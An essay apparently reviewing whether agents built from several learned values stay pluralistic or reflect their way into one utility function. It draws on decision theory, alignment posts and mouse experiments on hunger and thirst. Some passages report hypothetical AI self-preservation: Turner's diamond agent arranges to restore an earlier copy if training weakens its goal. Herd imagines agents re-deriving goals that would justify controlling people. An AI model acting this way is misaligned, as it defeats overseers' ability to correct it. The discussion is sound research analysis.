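Differences in belief can have a similar effect. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes work by Andrew Critch in which the parties to a joint agent transfer weight in its utility function among themselves. When their predictions differ, each party is willing to trade influence in futures it thinks unlikely for influence in those it expects. The best deals therefore multiply each party's weight by the probability it assigned to what actually happens. Suppose two shards start with equal weights, and on each of ten days one assigns a probability of 0.8 to what occurs and the other assigns 0.5. The better forecaster ends up with about 110 times the other's weight. How much this matters for shards depends on whether they share a model of the world, since shards that make the same predictions have no reason to make such trades. Udell allows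 for both possibilities.

### Preferences with gaps

The coherence argument's premise about dominated strategies can be challenged directly, because an agent can avoid every money pump without having a utility function. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives the example of someone who prefers both pepperoni and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, but who won't trade either topping for the other. No series of trades can leave this person worse off, yet no utility function describes their choices. If the two toppings had equal utility, the person would be willing to swap, and if one had higher utility, the person would trade the other for it.

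Wentworth showed that a committee can represent any preferences of this kind over finitely many options, as long as they contain no circles. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee accepts only changes that leave no member worse off. The pizza eater needs two members, one who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms. More complicated preferences may need more members.

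In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, Wentworth used financial markets as a real-world example. He had hoped to treat a market as an expected utility maximiser because that would make it easier to reason about, but then found an economics result called the nonexistence of a representative agent. What a market as a whole will buy depends on which traders hold the wealth, and that depends on the path prices took to reach their current levels. Two markets with identical prices today can therefore behave differently tomorrow, even though no one can extract free money from either. He argued that the coherence theorems rest on an unstated assumption that preferences do not depend on the path. He thought human behaviour looked highly path-dependent too, and that a negotiating committee was a better model of a person than a single maximiser.

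Thornley reviewed the results that people usually cite for the coherence argument and concluded that none supports its first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which concerns policies that no alternative dominates, assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

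The pizza eater violates the completeness axiom. Thornley distinguishes indifference from what he calls a *preferential gap*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose either pot once a dollar is added to it. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album has a preferential gap if they are still torn after a dollar is added to the egg.

Thornley traces a money pump for gaps to the philosopher Ruth Chang. A person starts with the egg and a dollar. They have no preference between that and the album, so they might trade for the album. They also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so they might then trade the album for the egg. They would then have the egg without the dollar, which is strictly worse than what they started with.

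However, their preferences did not require them to trade at either step. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one already turned down, which prevents the loss. A person who follows it can trade the egg and dollar for the album but won't then accept the egg alone. He shows that an agent who knows which trades are coming, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences can always follow the policy without acting against any preference. Some readers objected that he had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly and that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result deserves the name. They may be right, but their objection doesn't supply the missing premise.

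### Would a committee contract its way to one utility function?

Wentworth himself changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with David Lorell, he credits Nate Soares with persuading him that a committee with gaps in its preferences does leave gains unclaimed. The post imagines the two authors sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
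| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and either can veto a change. John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they would both gain if they could trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni.

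They can do this by signing a contract before the offers arrive. John agrees not to veto a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. One promise might apply more often than the other, so they set a probability that each one binds and draw lots at the start. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that John's promise would raise the chance of ending with anchovy by 10 percentage points and David's would lower it by 20. If John's promise always binds and David's binds half the time, the chance of anchovy stays the same, while 10 percentage points of probability move from mushroom to pepperoni. Each of them gains 0.1 in expected utility.

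Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. The egg, the egg with a dollar and the album fit that description. They show that if no such trio exists, the options fall into ranked groups, so a utility function describes the preferences. An agent that keeps making these improvements should therefore end up with a complete ranking.

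The argument is less general than it sounds. The committee in the example gets stuck at mushroom because it refuses every trade across a gap. An agent with Thornley's policy can make such trades, so it could go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, and it would not go back to mushroom because it would remember the pepperoni. It could get some of the same gains while keeping its gaps. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge other weaknesses. Their diners ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, and two diners with different beliefs about future offers might not find probabilities that suit them both. They also describe their argument as intuitive and not fully rigorous.

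Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists by arguing that if real markets have no single utility function, somebody could earn money by arranging the missing contracts. Most economists think that real markets lack one. They may be wrong, or such contracts may cost too much to write and enforce, in which case a mind made of shards could have the same difficulty. An agent that can edit its own parameters might find the contracts easier to make.

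The answer matters for AI safety. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposed training agents to have incomplete preferences so that they would be useful without resisting shutdown. If agents reliably come to complete their preferences, that protection might not last.

Who is right matters less for how many values an agent has. The pizza contract can leave the diners with a single ranking, from best to worst, of sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Both diners shaped it, since anchovy is above mushroom because of David's taste and pepperoni is above anchovy because of John's. The lottery adds some risk, since it may bind one diner and release the other. But a committee can become one utility maximiser without any member's preferences disappearing from the result.

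### Other things a mind could become

Anna Salamon's December 2024 post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* questions whether capable minds must end up as VNM-agents, which forever maximise a fixed utility function. Salamon guesses that this is one of several simple patterns a mind could settle into. Each would be stable under its own idealised assumptions, like the frictionless plane in a physics problem. People or language models that take VNM-agents as role models might become more like them for that reason alone.

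Salamon's tentative example of another pattern is an economy, which violates Independence. If a trader who cares a great deal about floods spends her savings preparing for one and it doesn't come, she has less money left, so the economy produces less of what she wants. The chance of a flood has changed what the economy pursues even though no flood came. Economies nevertheless get better at getting things done over time. Salamon admits that she has no mathematical account of how an economy protects itself from thieves or armies, but she also has no such account of how a VNM-agent stops new goals from taking over parts of its machinery.

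A commenter replied that, other things equal, agents that care only about the distant future will outcompete the rest, if "outcompete" means having more effect on the distant future. Salamon answered that such agents might find it useful to create others with different motives. For example, a mind that wants only to map one branch of mathematics might finish sooner by creating researchers who enjoy mathematics in general and need little supervision.

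The case for a fixed utility function also depends on the agent already knowing what it values. Another commenter gave the example of a vase designer who cares about weight, strength, cost and beauty. The designer can combine these into one score, but only by guessing the trade-offs before there are any vases to compare. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) makes a related point formally. It notes that the best arguments for maximising expected utility depend on stable values, and it models agents that refine their values as they go. In its bargaining models, refinement tends to leave every party better off, and agents that refine their preferences do better than naive expected utility maximisers. This is a reason to delay any binding agreement between shards while the agent is still learning how valuable each one is.

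## Would an agent that can revise its own values keep several of them?

So far the agent has had to work with the shards that training gave it. An agent that could edit its own parameters or choose its further training could change those shards. Several motives might then survive training and be consistent with each other, but still disappear once the agent examined them.

An agent with one goal has a clear reason to protect it, but it is less clear what an agent with many goals will do. In *The alignment stability problem* (2023), Seth Herd, whose work on alignment draws on models of the human brain, thought that reflection and self-modification could well reduce many goals to one. He believed that this does not happen to people, but added that people have limited intelligence and little power to modify themselves.

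In Herd's example, people who lose their religion mostly still want to help others and change only their beliefs about how to do it. But human lives are short, and the brain keeps rewarding people for making others happy. Herd allows that these rewards may keep the goal in place. An AI system would stop receiving such rewards once its training ended.

### Erasing unwanted desires

Herd did not describe how the collapse would happen, but Steven Byrnes had suggested one way in 2022. In a comment on Udell's *Shard Theory*, he warned that an AI might erase some of its desires, including those on which human flourishing depends, to become more coherent. He agreed that training tends to produce a mess of possibly inconsistent desires, and that a far-sighted agent will try to preserve its current desires. But people also try to get rid of desires they dislike, and ordinary tricks for breaking habits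 often work without direct access to the brain.

An agent can preserve some of its desires while erasing others. For example, a smoker who wants to quit protects that desire by weakening the craving for cigarettes.

Another reader of Udell's overview said that if they could change their own values, they would probably keep a handful of goals, such as having a positive impact, gaining money or power, and becoming extremely good at some skill, and drop the rest, including the desires for good food and revenge. It worried them that the goals they would keep felt more like maximising something. Their answer suggests that some people keep a complex balance of values only because they can't change it. But this is one person's guess, and they would still keep several goals.

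Udell's own account of reflection is more hopeful. He suggests that capable shards will look for a common rule that gives each of them what it wants in the situations it cares about, much as philosophers test moral theories against their intuitions. All the capable shards would survive such a search, but the rule could recommend anything in situations that none of them cares about yet. An agent that has just gained new powers will meet many such situations.

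As a remedy, Byrnes considered training the AI to have a strong preference against erasing its desires. Someone replied that developers who understood how rewards produce shards would also know how to shape the way shards interact. Byrnes expected this to be harder. A developer can guess what a robot is thinking about when it looks at a dirty plate and reward it accordingly, but would need very good tools for reading its internal activity to know what to reward when it thinks about its own desires.

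### The diamond dispute

Alex Turner told a much more detailed story about reflection in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). The aim is to train an AI that makes lots of diamonds. Turner uses diamonds instead of human values to keep the exercise simple, and counts the training as a success even if the AI kills everyone, as long as it then makes the diamonds.

The agent starts with a concept of diamonds, which it has learned by predicting large amounts of data and imitating people. Developers reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects instead. They then set it harder tasks, such as chess games and mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. They also offer it choices between two diamonds for certain and an even chance of five, penalising it for taking the two and rewarding it for taking the chance. This pushes the agent towards the option with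 more diamonds on average. By the end, it has a strong diamond shard that is active in most situations, a power-seeking shard active in nearly as many, and narrower shards for reward, games and human approval.

The agent also learns to model itself, because its own behaviour affects what it will observe. In Turner's example, a person wants pretzels only when they are near a bag. Unless they know this about themselves, they will wrongly predict that they can walk past the bag without eating any. Once the agent can predict how further training would change its shards, it takes precautions. It might arrange to restore an earlier copy of itself if its interest in diamonds fell.

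The story ends with a values handshake, in which the agent settles on one stable utility function that serves its most powerful and reflective shards. This removes conflicts between its values. For example, a shard for looking at diamonds might keep the agent beside a nearby stone while its chance to acquire a hundred others runs out. If it fetched the hundred first, it would have more diamonds and could still look at the nearby one afterwards. Turner doesn't expect the utility function to depend only on diamonds. He thinks it would be extremely hard to produce an agent that settles on maximising a single familiar quantity.

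Nate Soares replied that reflection would ruin the plan. Training demanding enough to make the agent intelligent would also give it goals about understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Its interest in diamonds might itself be a collection of interests, such as in glittering things and stones cut in a certain style. The outcome of reflection would depend heavily on how the agent resolved conflicts among all these goals and interests.

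Soares illustrated this with people who could never kill a hundred thousand others one after another but could still drop a nuclear bomb. If they noticed the inconsistency, they might decide to care about distant people as much as about those in front of them, or they might decide that people in front of them deserve no more concern than distant people get. The stronger motive does not always prevail. Someone may love mocking the members of a rival group and feel only faint unease about it, yet the unease may outlast the enjoyment.

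Turner answered that the diamond shard would influence how the agent revises its values. If the agent mostly decides by asking which plan leads to more diamonds, it will reject a plan to adopt a utility function that neglects them. He thought that a motive's strength gives some evidence about whether it will last, but that a shard also has to be active across many situations, including reflection. A taste for mockery might disappear because it directly opposes kindness and empathy. A shard for making diamonds and a shard for making staples compete only for materials and energy, which they could divide, for example if one kind of comet suited diamonds and another suited staples. Turner still considered Soares's worry plausible.

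His answer is convincing where one shard is strong and its target is clear, but less so when reflection changes what a value is about. In the bombing example, the person has to decide how far concern for other people extends, not whether other values outweigh it, and could regard either decision as faithful to that concern. Turner raises the same difficulty for diamonds in one of his open questions. An agent that values being near diamonds might believe that it is a robot with a single body, then discover that it is running across a server farm. It can't reject plans that would take it away from diamonds until it has decided where it is.

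The answer also gives little protection to weak shards. The human-approval shard in Turner's story is weak and mainly active near people, so it might have little influence on a utility function the agent adopts on its own. The agent could keep several values and still lose the one its developers cared about most.

### Which shards take part in reflection?

One commenter on the dispute expected an agent that reflects on its values to favour very few shards. On this view, the agent would mostly keep the values of the one or few shards most closely connected to the planning machinery that first does the reflecting, rather than a weighted mixture of everything it had cared about. Shards for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage because the agent uses them when it plans. Shards that make the agent safe might be weaker additions, which it would treat as obstacles when planning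 with the stronger ones.

The commenter compared such additions to their own urge to eat ice cream whenever they saw it. They did not think eating ice cream was morally valuable in itself, and didn't expect the urge to be among their values after ideal reflection.

Suppose someone with this urge is writing a shopping list on Sunday evening. No ice cream is in sight, so the urge is idle, while concerns about health and money are active. They leave ice cream off the list, and if a pill could remove the urge, they might take it. This fits the proposal well, because a shard that is idle while the agent plans has no influence over plans about the shard's future.

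But plenty of people would refuse the pill. They enjoy ice cream, they know this even when there is none in front of them, and they look forward to having some on holiday. They can consider that enjoyment when they reflect, even if they don't feel the urge then. Other people wouldn't bother with the pill because the urge does them so little harm. A shard probably isn't at much risk unless it is inactive while the agent reflects and also interferes with something the agent cares about when reflecting.

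The example also gives no reason to expect only one or two shards to survive reflection. A parent planning the week may think about the children, a deadline, an elderly father and Friday's card game, even though none of these is present. How many shards survive should depend on how many are active when the agent plans.

Training can affect that number. Another reader suggested treating self-reflection as a context like any other, in which developers could reward the agent for reaching the conclusions they want. The reader could not say how strongly training in mazes would activate a diamond shard when the agent was thinking about itself. Similarly, if only its owner's voice triggers the household robot's companionship shard, and the robot reviews its motives at night in its charging dock, the shard will not influence the review. It would have been more likely to do so if developers had also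 rewarded the robot for planning her week.

### How a broader value can replace several others

Values can also disappear without being outcompeted by other values. In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo describes a process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity.

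Ngo's example is someone who values honesty for its own sake. Suppose she also values kindness, and a dying uncle asks her whether his estranged son has forgiven him. The son hasn't. The honest answer would be unkind, and she has no rule for deciding between the two values. She asks herself why they matter and concludes that both are good for people. From then on she cares about people's welfare and regards honesty and kindness as ways to promote it. Her new value is simpler than the old pair and gives her an answer where they conflicted. But she no longer has any reason to tell the truth when a lie would do more good, so she starts lying in those cases.

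Suppose that the lie to her uncle adds 2 units of welfare and that she used to subtract 5 for any lie. The lie once scored −3, so she would have told the truth. Now she subtracts nothing, so it scores 2 and she lies. A lie that reduced welfare by 4 would have scored −9 before and scores −4 now, so she rejects it in both cases. Someone who only ever saw her turn down harmful lies would not notice the change.

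Ngo thinks an agent that systematizes balances simplicity against what he calls conservatism, or keeping its existing values and goals. His clearest case of simplicity outweighing conservatism is utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare, which he notes mostly attracts people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. An AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematize them into the goal of gaining power over the world. One that valued obedience and human morality might end up trying to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

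In a neural network, both pressures could come from training. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and developers often strengthen that tendency on purpose. Training also changes the network in small steps, which helps preserve what is already there. Ngo expects early human-level systems to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains, so they need to simplify less.

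### Merging and deleting

When an agent merges values, each of the old ones still affects what the new one recommends. The household robot might replace its separate shards for dishes, floors and laundry with a single desire for a tidy home, and it would still wash dishes because a tidy home requires it. A deleted value no longer affects anything the agent does. The woman in effect deleted her honesty in the cases where it used to make a difference on its own, even though it seems at first to have merged into her concern for welfare.

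Merging values can also lead an agent to drop one. Ngo imagines an agent that has merged all but one of its values. The remaining value makes the agent's motives much more complicated, so a pressure towards simplicity may remove it. For example, the robot might merge cleaning, cooking and shopping into a desire to run the household well, but listening to its owner's old stories doesn't fit. Listening, which was one shard among many before the merger, is now the only exception, and dropping it would leave the robot with a single value.

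A commenter on Ngo's essay described another reason an agent might delete a value. Suppose the robot likes playing loud music, which is always worth 2 to it but always reduces the value it gets from company by 3 and from tidiness by 1. The total loss of 4 always outweighs the gain of 2, so the robot could delete the desire, behave exactly as before and use less computation. If the desire rose to 6 on the owner's birthday, the robot could replace it with a simpler one that was active only on that day.

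This kind of pruning removes only desires that have already stopped affecting behaviour, but those desires could affect it again if circumstances changed. If the owner moved out, playing music would no longer mean giving up any company, and the robot would start to play only if it had kept its desire for music. An agent that isn't sure what its future holds therefore has a reason to keep desires that are currently always outweighed.

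### Does an agent need simpler values?

The same commenter doubted that an agent would choose to systematize its values at all. Someone who cares about honesty and kindness for their own sake can use welfare as a quick guide when there is no time to think, and check later that it still serves both values. Discovering a simpler idea behind two values is not a reason to stop caring about them. The agent would switch only if its desire for simplicity were stronger than the values being replaced, and that desire would favor having no values at all, since that is simplest.

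Ngo answered that the old values are often unclear. A person who values honesty may not know whether a misleading silence counts as a lie, or how to decide what to do when honesty conflicts with another value. Capable minds will notice such gaps and try to fix them. He also thought a new concept can change how people understand an old one. Before Darwin, people could see that animals suited their surroundings but had only a confused idea of what this meant.

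Other readers asked why gaps need fixing. When two values conflict, people often follow whichever feels stronger at the time. They can also keep both values by adding an exception, such as letting kindness override honesty at a deathbed. One reader compared this to chess, where experts develop increasingly detailed rules full of exceptions.

These replies seem right about what an agent needs in order to act. An agent that follows its stronger feeling can always choose, although its choices may be inconsistent if its feelings depend on mood or on how someone phrases the question. An agent that wants consistency can give its values fixed weights and keep them all. The case for fewer values depends on how much the agent, or its training, favours simplicity. The commenter's doubts apply best to an agent that decides for itself whether to change, since training could simplify a network's values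 without the network choosing it.

People seem to systematize their values only in part. Ngo notes that they do it far more with morality than with food, where few feel any need for a theory. One commenter doubted that even committed utilitarians had gone as far as they claimed. To this commenter, many seemed to have explicit beliefs that conflicted with, and sometimes suppressed, their other motives. Another suggested that people simplify their morality to make it easier to reason about in words, to gain status as philosophers, or to show others that they hold approved values. If so, an AI in different circumstances might be under much less pressure to systematize its values.

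### Language models that reconsider their goals

Language models made the question more practical, because they can reason about their goals in words. A value or safeguard is *reflectively stable* if the agent would keep it after examining it and gaining the power to change it. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) noted that the language models of the time showed no obvious problems with reflective stability, and that researchers disagreed over whether anyone had to solve such problems before safely delegating intellectual work to AI. In an earlier post of the same title (February 2024), Lucassen had distinguished alignment approaches meant to survive an AI's reflection on its values from those that are not.

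Lucassen and colleagues proposed that problems could arise through *counterfactual priority change*. An agent that is stuck on a task may ask whether it would still prioritize the task, knowing what it knows now. This habit is useful for a robot that has spent an hour on one burnt pan and should consider whether to continue. But it could also lead an agent to reconsider priorities that its developers want it to keep. The danger is greater if the agent's preferences are unstable, because each review may then produce a different answer. They designed preliminary tests for both risk factors and tried them on models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations.

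Herd developed a similar argument in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). He imagines a helpful language-model agent comparing product reviews. After sorting out the fake ones, it asks why it did so, and answers that it wanted to evaluate the product. It then asks why it wanted that, and answers that the user requested it. Usually the agent will then hand over its results. But it could also ask why it follows users' requests, and its training may not have given it a clear answer.

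Training on long tasks discourages an agent from changing its goal halfway, because an agent that does so fails the task and earns less reward. Herd argues that this pressure will be only just strong enough to prevent such changes during training, because it weakens once the agent stops making them. The same training rewards careful reasoning about what a request means and which smaller goals would serve it. An agent that remembers its conclusions might need to question its main goal only once for the effects to last.

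Herd also describes how reflection could make an agent's goals permanent. Suppose an agent wants to make paperclips and collect stamps. It realises that the two goals compete for its time, and that its future self might neglect either one. This gives it a reason to decide which matters more and make the decision binding. Herd once hoped that this would preserve the goals developers had intended. He now thinks it more likely that the agent will first re-examine what its goals really are.

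This argument supports collapse less than Herd's earlier claim does. An agent that ranks paperclips above stamps still wants stamps, and may collect them whenever doing so doesn't leave it with fewer paperclips. The conclusions Herd thinks an agent could reach also vary. It might decide that its goal is to follow instructions, or that keeping people from harm overrides everything else and justifies controlling them. It might combine many small goals into one, or find that it has many narrow goals and no general ones.

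### Tests from 2026

Herd found no experiments up to September 2025 that directly studied the effects of reasoning about goals. The closest later test is in Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026). He let six language models, released between 2024 and late 2025, rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each of the 54 runs started with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations with a copy of itself, and either adopted it or declared that no more changes were needed. Some runs had no assigned aim, some asked the model to make itself happier, and others asked it to make itself better by whatever standard it chose.

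The models kept several stated values instead of reducing them to one. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred across all six models and lasted through many revisions, including one run in which GPT-4o reached version 101. GPT-4o's wording changed constantly. Between versions 49 and 50, it kept the same eight sections and mostly swapped labels and adjectives, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Innovative" with "Pioneering", but described the result as a significant improvement.

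Revision also didn't reliably make the prompts simpler. The two Claude models wrote short prompts and chose to stop in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine. When GPT-5.1's task was to make itself happier, it kept adding permissions to feel good, and its prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800.

This is some evidence against a quick collapse, but the models were editing a text, not their parameters. The same trained network wrote every version, so it could put back any value that an earlier version had dropped. It is also easy to keep several values in a prompt, since including honesty doesn't require removing curiosity. Stroganov measured what the prompts contained but not how the models behaved when given them.

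Reasoning can still change which values a model expresses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compared models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning, using ten kinds of value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. On average, reasoning raised the scores for hedonism by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, and lowered the score for power by 0.014. The commenter on the diamond dispute expected planning to favour power-seeking motives, in which case one might have predicted a higher score for power. This is a weak test, because a model that expresses less interest in power after a few lines of reasoning has not decided anything about its own future motives.

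## How animals choose between competing needs

Defenders of shard theory often respond to predictions that one value will come to dominate the others by pointing out that people and animals keep several motives throughout their lives. Hunger and thirst are good motives for testing this response because an experimenter can induce both, offer food and water side by side, and record what the animal takes.

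### One body, one action at a time

Like the household robot, an animal has only one body, so it has to settle conflicts between its needs after it notices what is available and before it moves. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, describe two ways to do this. The brain could combine all the needs into one measure of how well off the animal is and rate each action by that measure. Or separate systems could each rate the actions for a single need, and the brain would combine their ratings only when choosing what to do.

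Many neuroscientists attribute the final choice to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that receive signals from most of the cortex. On a common account, the basal ganglia inhibit the circuits that produce movement by default, and they select an action by lifting the inhibition for that action alone. This arrangement would let one motive alone control behavior for a moment without weakening the others, which could take over a few seconds later. But for a thirsty animal to pick water, its brain also needs some measure of what each action is worth to the animal in its present state.

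### Reward as the reduction of a deficit

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose such a measure. In their model, the reward comes from the state of the body instead of arriving from outside. Each regulated quantity, such as blood glucose or temperature, has a setpoint. The animal's *drive* measures how far all of these quantities are from their setpoints:

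D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of quantity i and hᵢ* is its setpoint. The numbers n and m control how steeply the drive grows with each deficit and how the deficits interact. The reward for eating or drinking is the drive beforehand minus the drive afterwards.

With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the sum of the squared deficits. Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 2 units short of water, for a drive of 16 + 4 = 20. One unit of food cuts the food term from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. One unit of water cuts the water term from 4 to 1, a reward of 3, so the animal should eat. A second unit of food gives a reward of 5 and leaves both deficits at 2, so the next unit of either gives a reward of 3. If the animal eats again, the next unit of food gives a reward of only 1 while water still gives 3, so it should drink. From then on, an animal that always takes the larger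 reward will alternate.

Once both deficits are zero, another unit of water raises the drive from 0 to 1, which is a reward of −1. Rewards in this model therefore fall with use, which is what kept both of the household robot's shards active, but here they also become negative when the animal takes too much.

The six rewards add up to 20 whatever order the animal eats and drinks in, because each is a difference between successive values of the same drive. If animals didn't prefer earlier rewards, one that nearly died of thirst before drinking would earn as much as one that drank straight away. Keramati and Gutkin prove that when an animal discounts later rewards, maximising reward is equivalent to minimising its discounted deviations from the setpoints. They take this as a reason animals discount.

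The gain from alternating is small, however. Starting from deficits of 2 in both food and water, an animal that alternates earns rewards of 3, 3, 1 and 1, while one that eats twice and then drinks twice earns 3, 1, 3 and 1. If each reward counts for 10% less than the one before it, the totals are 7.24 and 7.06. Even a slight penalty for switching could make it better to satisfy one need before turning to the other.

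In the squared version, hunger does not affect the value of water. Keramati and Gutkin prefer n > m > 1, which makes the needs compete. With n = 4 and m = 2, the first unit of water in the example would be worth 3 to an animal that had eaten enough, but only 0.46 to one 4 units short of food. Keramati and Gutkin chose this property to match evidence that a strong need can suppress interest in other things. For example, animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus.

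Later papers connect the model more closely to the brain. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* adds an account of how the basal ganglia adjust learned values to the body's current state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the model to dopamine signals that depend on both the taste of sodium and the animal's appetite for it.

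### Balancing needs over a lifetime

A reward based on deficits can also keep an agent balanced over long periods. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained simulated four-legged animals on a squared-deficit reward, with small penalties for effort and bad posture. Each animal walked around a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls. The two colours supplied different nutrients, and the animal died if its level of either nutrient went too far above or below the setpoint. The trained animals foraged in patterns like those biologists have measured in real animals, and changing the weights on the two nutrients changed the pattern.

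*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes an earlier simulation in which a simple reward for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour. Such a reward treats surplus food the same as needed food, so the agent has no reason to stop when it has had enough.

Yoshida and colleagues reproduced patterns in how animals eat when they can't satisfy both needs exactly. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of protein and carbohydrate, but its only food contains two units of protein for every unit of carbohydrate. It could eat 12 units of protein and 6 of carbohydrate, which minimizes the straight-line distance to its target. It could eat about 13.3 units of protein and 6.7 of carbohydrate, so that its protein surplus equals its carbohydrate shortage. Or it could ignore carbohydrate and stop once it had enough protein, at 10 units of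 protein and 5 of carbohydrate. Different species behave in each of these ways.

Yoshida and colleagues kept the reward the same and produced all three patterns by changing the simulated metabolism. For example, the equal-shortfall pattern appeared when the body could use a surplus of one nutrient to make up for a lack of the other. So even a lopsided diet is weak evidence about an animal's motives, because it may reflect what food is available or what the body can convert.

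### Hungry and thirsty mice

Aristotle wondered whether a person who was equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and water placed equally far away, and later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) restricted the food and water of 15 mice and observed their choices over 22 sessions. In each session, they held a mouse's head still in front of two spouts, one for water and one for salted liquid food. One odour signalled that both were available, and the mouse received about five microlitres from whichever spout it licked first. On a third of the trials, a different odour signalled that neither was available. The session continued for hundreds of trials, until the mouse wanted no more of either.

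Richman and colleagues compared the mice's choices between food and water with those three strategies would produce. A mouse with a strict hierarchy of needs would satisfy one completely before turning to the other. A mouse that kept comparing its needs would reduce the larger one until the two were equal and then alternate regularly, with some delay because the body takes time to register food and water. A mouse that chose at random would switch often, because runs of the same choice average only two when both options are equally likely.

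The mice instead chose the same reward many times in a row and then switched suddenly. When their hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time. The lengths of these bouts fitted a constant 6% chance of switching after each choice, which makes the average bout about 16 choices long. The length of one bout did not help to predict the length of the next.

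The mice therefore did not show the regular alternation that the simple deficit model suggests. Physical effort is an unlikely explanation, because the spouts were equally near. In another version of the experiment, freely moving mice had to run across the chamber and back to get the same reward again, and they still chose in bouts. The salty food doesn't seem to have caused the switches either, since eating more in one bout did not lead to more drinking in the next. The mental effort of changing goals is harder to rule out. The result is compatible with Keramati and Gutkin's model, which specifies what is rewarding but not how the brain turns rewards into choices, but the mice were clearly not working out which deficit was larger before every lick.

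The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more likely it was to choose water, but its previous choice predicted the next one better than its needs did. Richman and colleagues had no direct measure of hunger or thirst during the session. They inferred both from how much food and water the mouse went on to take before it stopped, so their estimates depend on the same behaviour they were trying to explain.

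Long bouts are compatible with an even division between needs. Suppose that after each choice a mouse leaves food with probability f, or leaves water with probability w. In the long run, the share of its choices that go to food is

w / (f + w)

Suppose that at each choice a mouse switches from food to water with probability f, and from water to food with probability w. If both probabilities are 0.1, food gets half of the choices in the long run. If greater hunger lowers f to 0.05 and raises w to 0.15, food gets 75%, although the mouse still repeats its previous choice at least 85% of the time. Someone who watched only a dozen choices could easily conclude that the mouse had no interest in water. One need can therefore control almost every choice for a short period even when both get equal shares over an hour, and modest changes in the chance of switching are enough to adjust those shares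 as needs change.

### What keeps a bout going?

To find out, Richman and colleagues recorded from seven mice using four probes with 1,536 channels in total. They concentrated on the second before each odour, when the mouse didn't know whether a reward was about to become available. About 20% of the recorded neurons already carried information about which reward the mouse would choose next. These neurons were in the hypothalamus, the midbrain, the frontal cortex and the striatum, which is the main input region of the basal ganglia. Their activity predicted the next choice about as well after an unrewarded trial as after a rewarded one, so the activity wasn't just an after-effect of the last reward.

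The mathematical model they propose comes from the physics of diffusion. Picture a ball rolling on a surface with three hollows, one for food, one for water and one for the animal's other needs. The ball's position represents the state of the neurons that track needs. Hunger deepens the food hollow, thirst deepens the water hollow, and eating or drinking makes the corresponding hollow shallower. The ball moves by the rule

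change in position = a · (downhill slope) + b · (random push)

and its position when a reward becomes available determines what the mouse does. The slope tends to hold the ball where it is, which makes choices persist. Occasionally a series of random pushes carries it over a ridge into another hollow, and the mouse switches. With a much larger than b, the animal would get stuck on one goal, and with b much larger than a, it would keep changing its mind.

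With three fitted parameters, Richman and colleagues' model reproduced the bout lengths and the influence of need on choice. The model also predicts that a mouse is more likely to switch after a longer wait between choices, even if its needs stay the same, because the ball has had more time to wander. The mice showed this trend, though the fit was loose (R² = 0.41). Just before a switch, the recorded activity was closer to the midpoint between food and water and predicted the next choice less well, as the model would predict if the ball were near a ridge.

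A further experiment tested whether thirst changes this state. Certain neurons near the centre of the brain respond when the blood becomes too concentrated, and activating them makes a mouse drink. Richman and colleagues used light to activate these neurons for ten seconds at a time in mice that were hungry but had drunk freely. Some pulses made a mouse switch from food to water, and others had no effect on its choices. When a mouse switched, it kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. If thirst controlled choice directly, its effects should have been more consistent and ended sooner.

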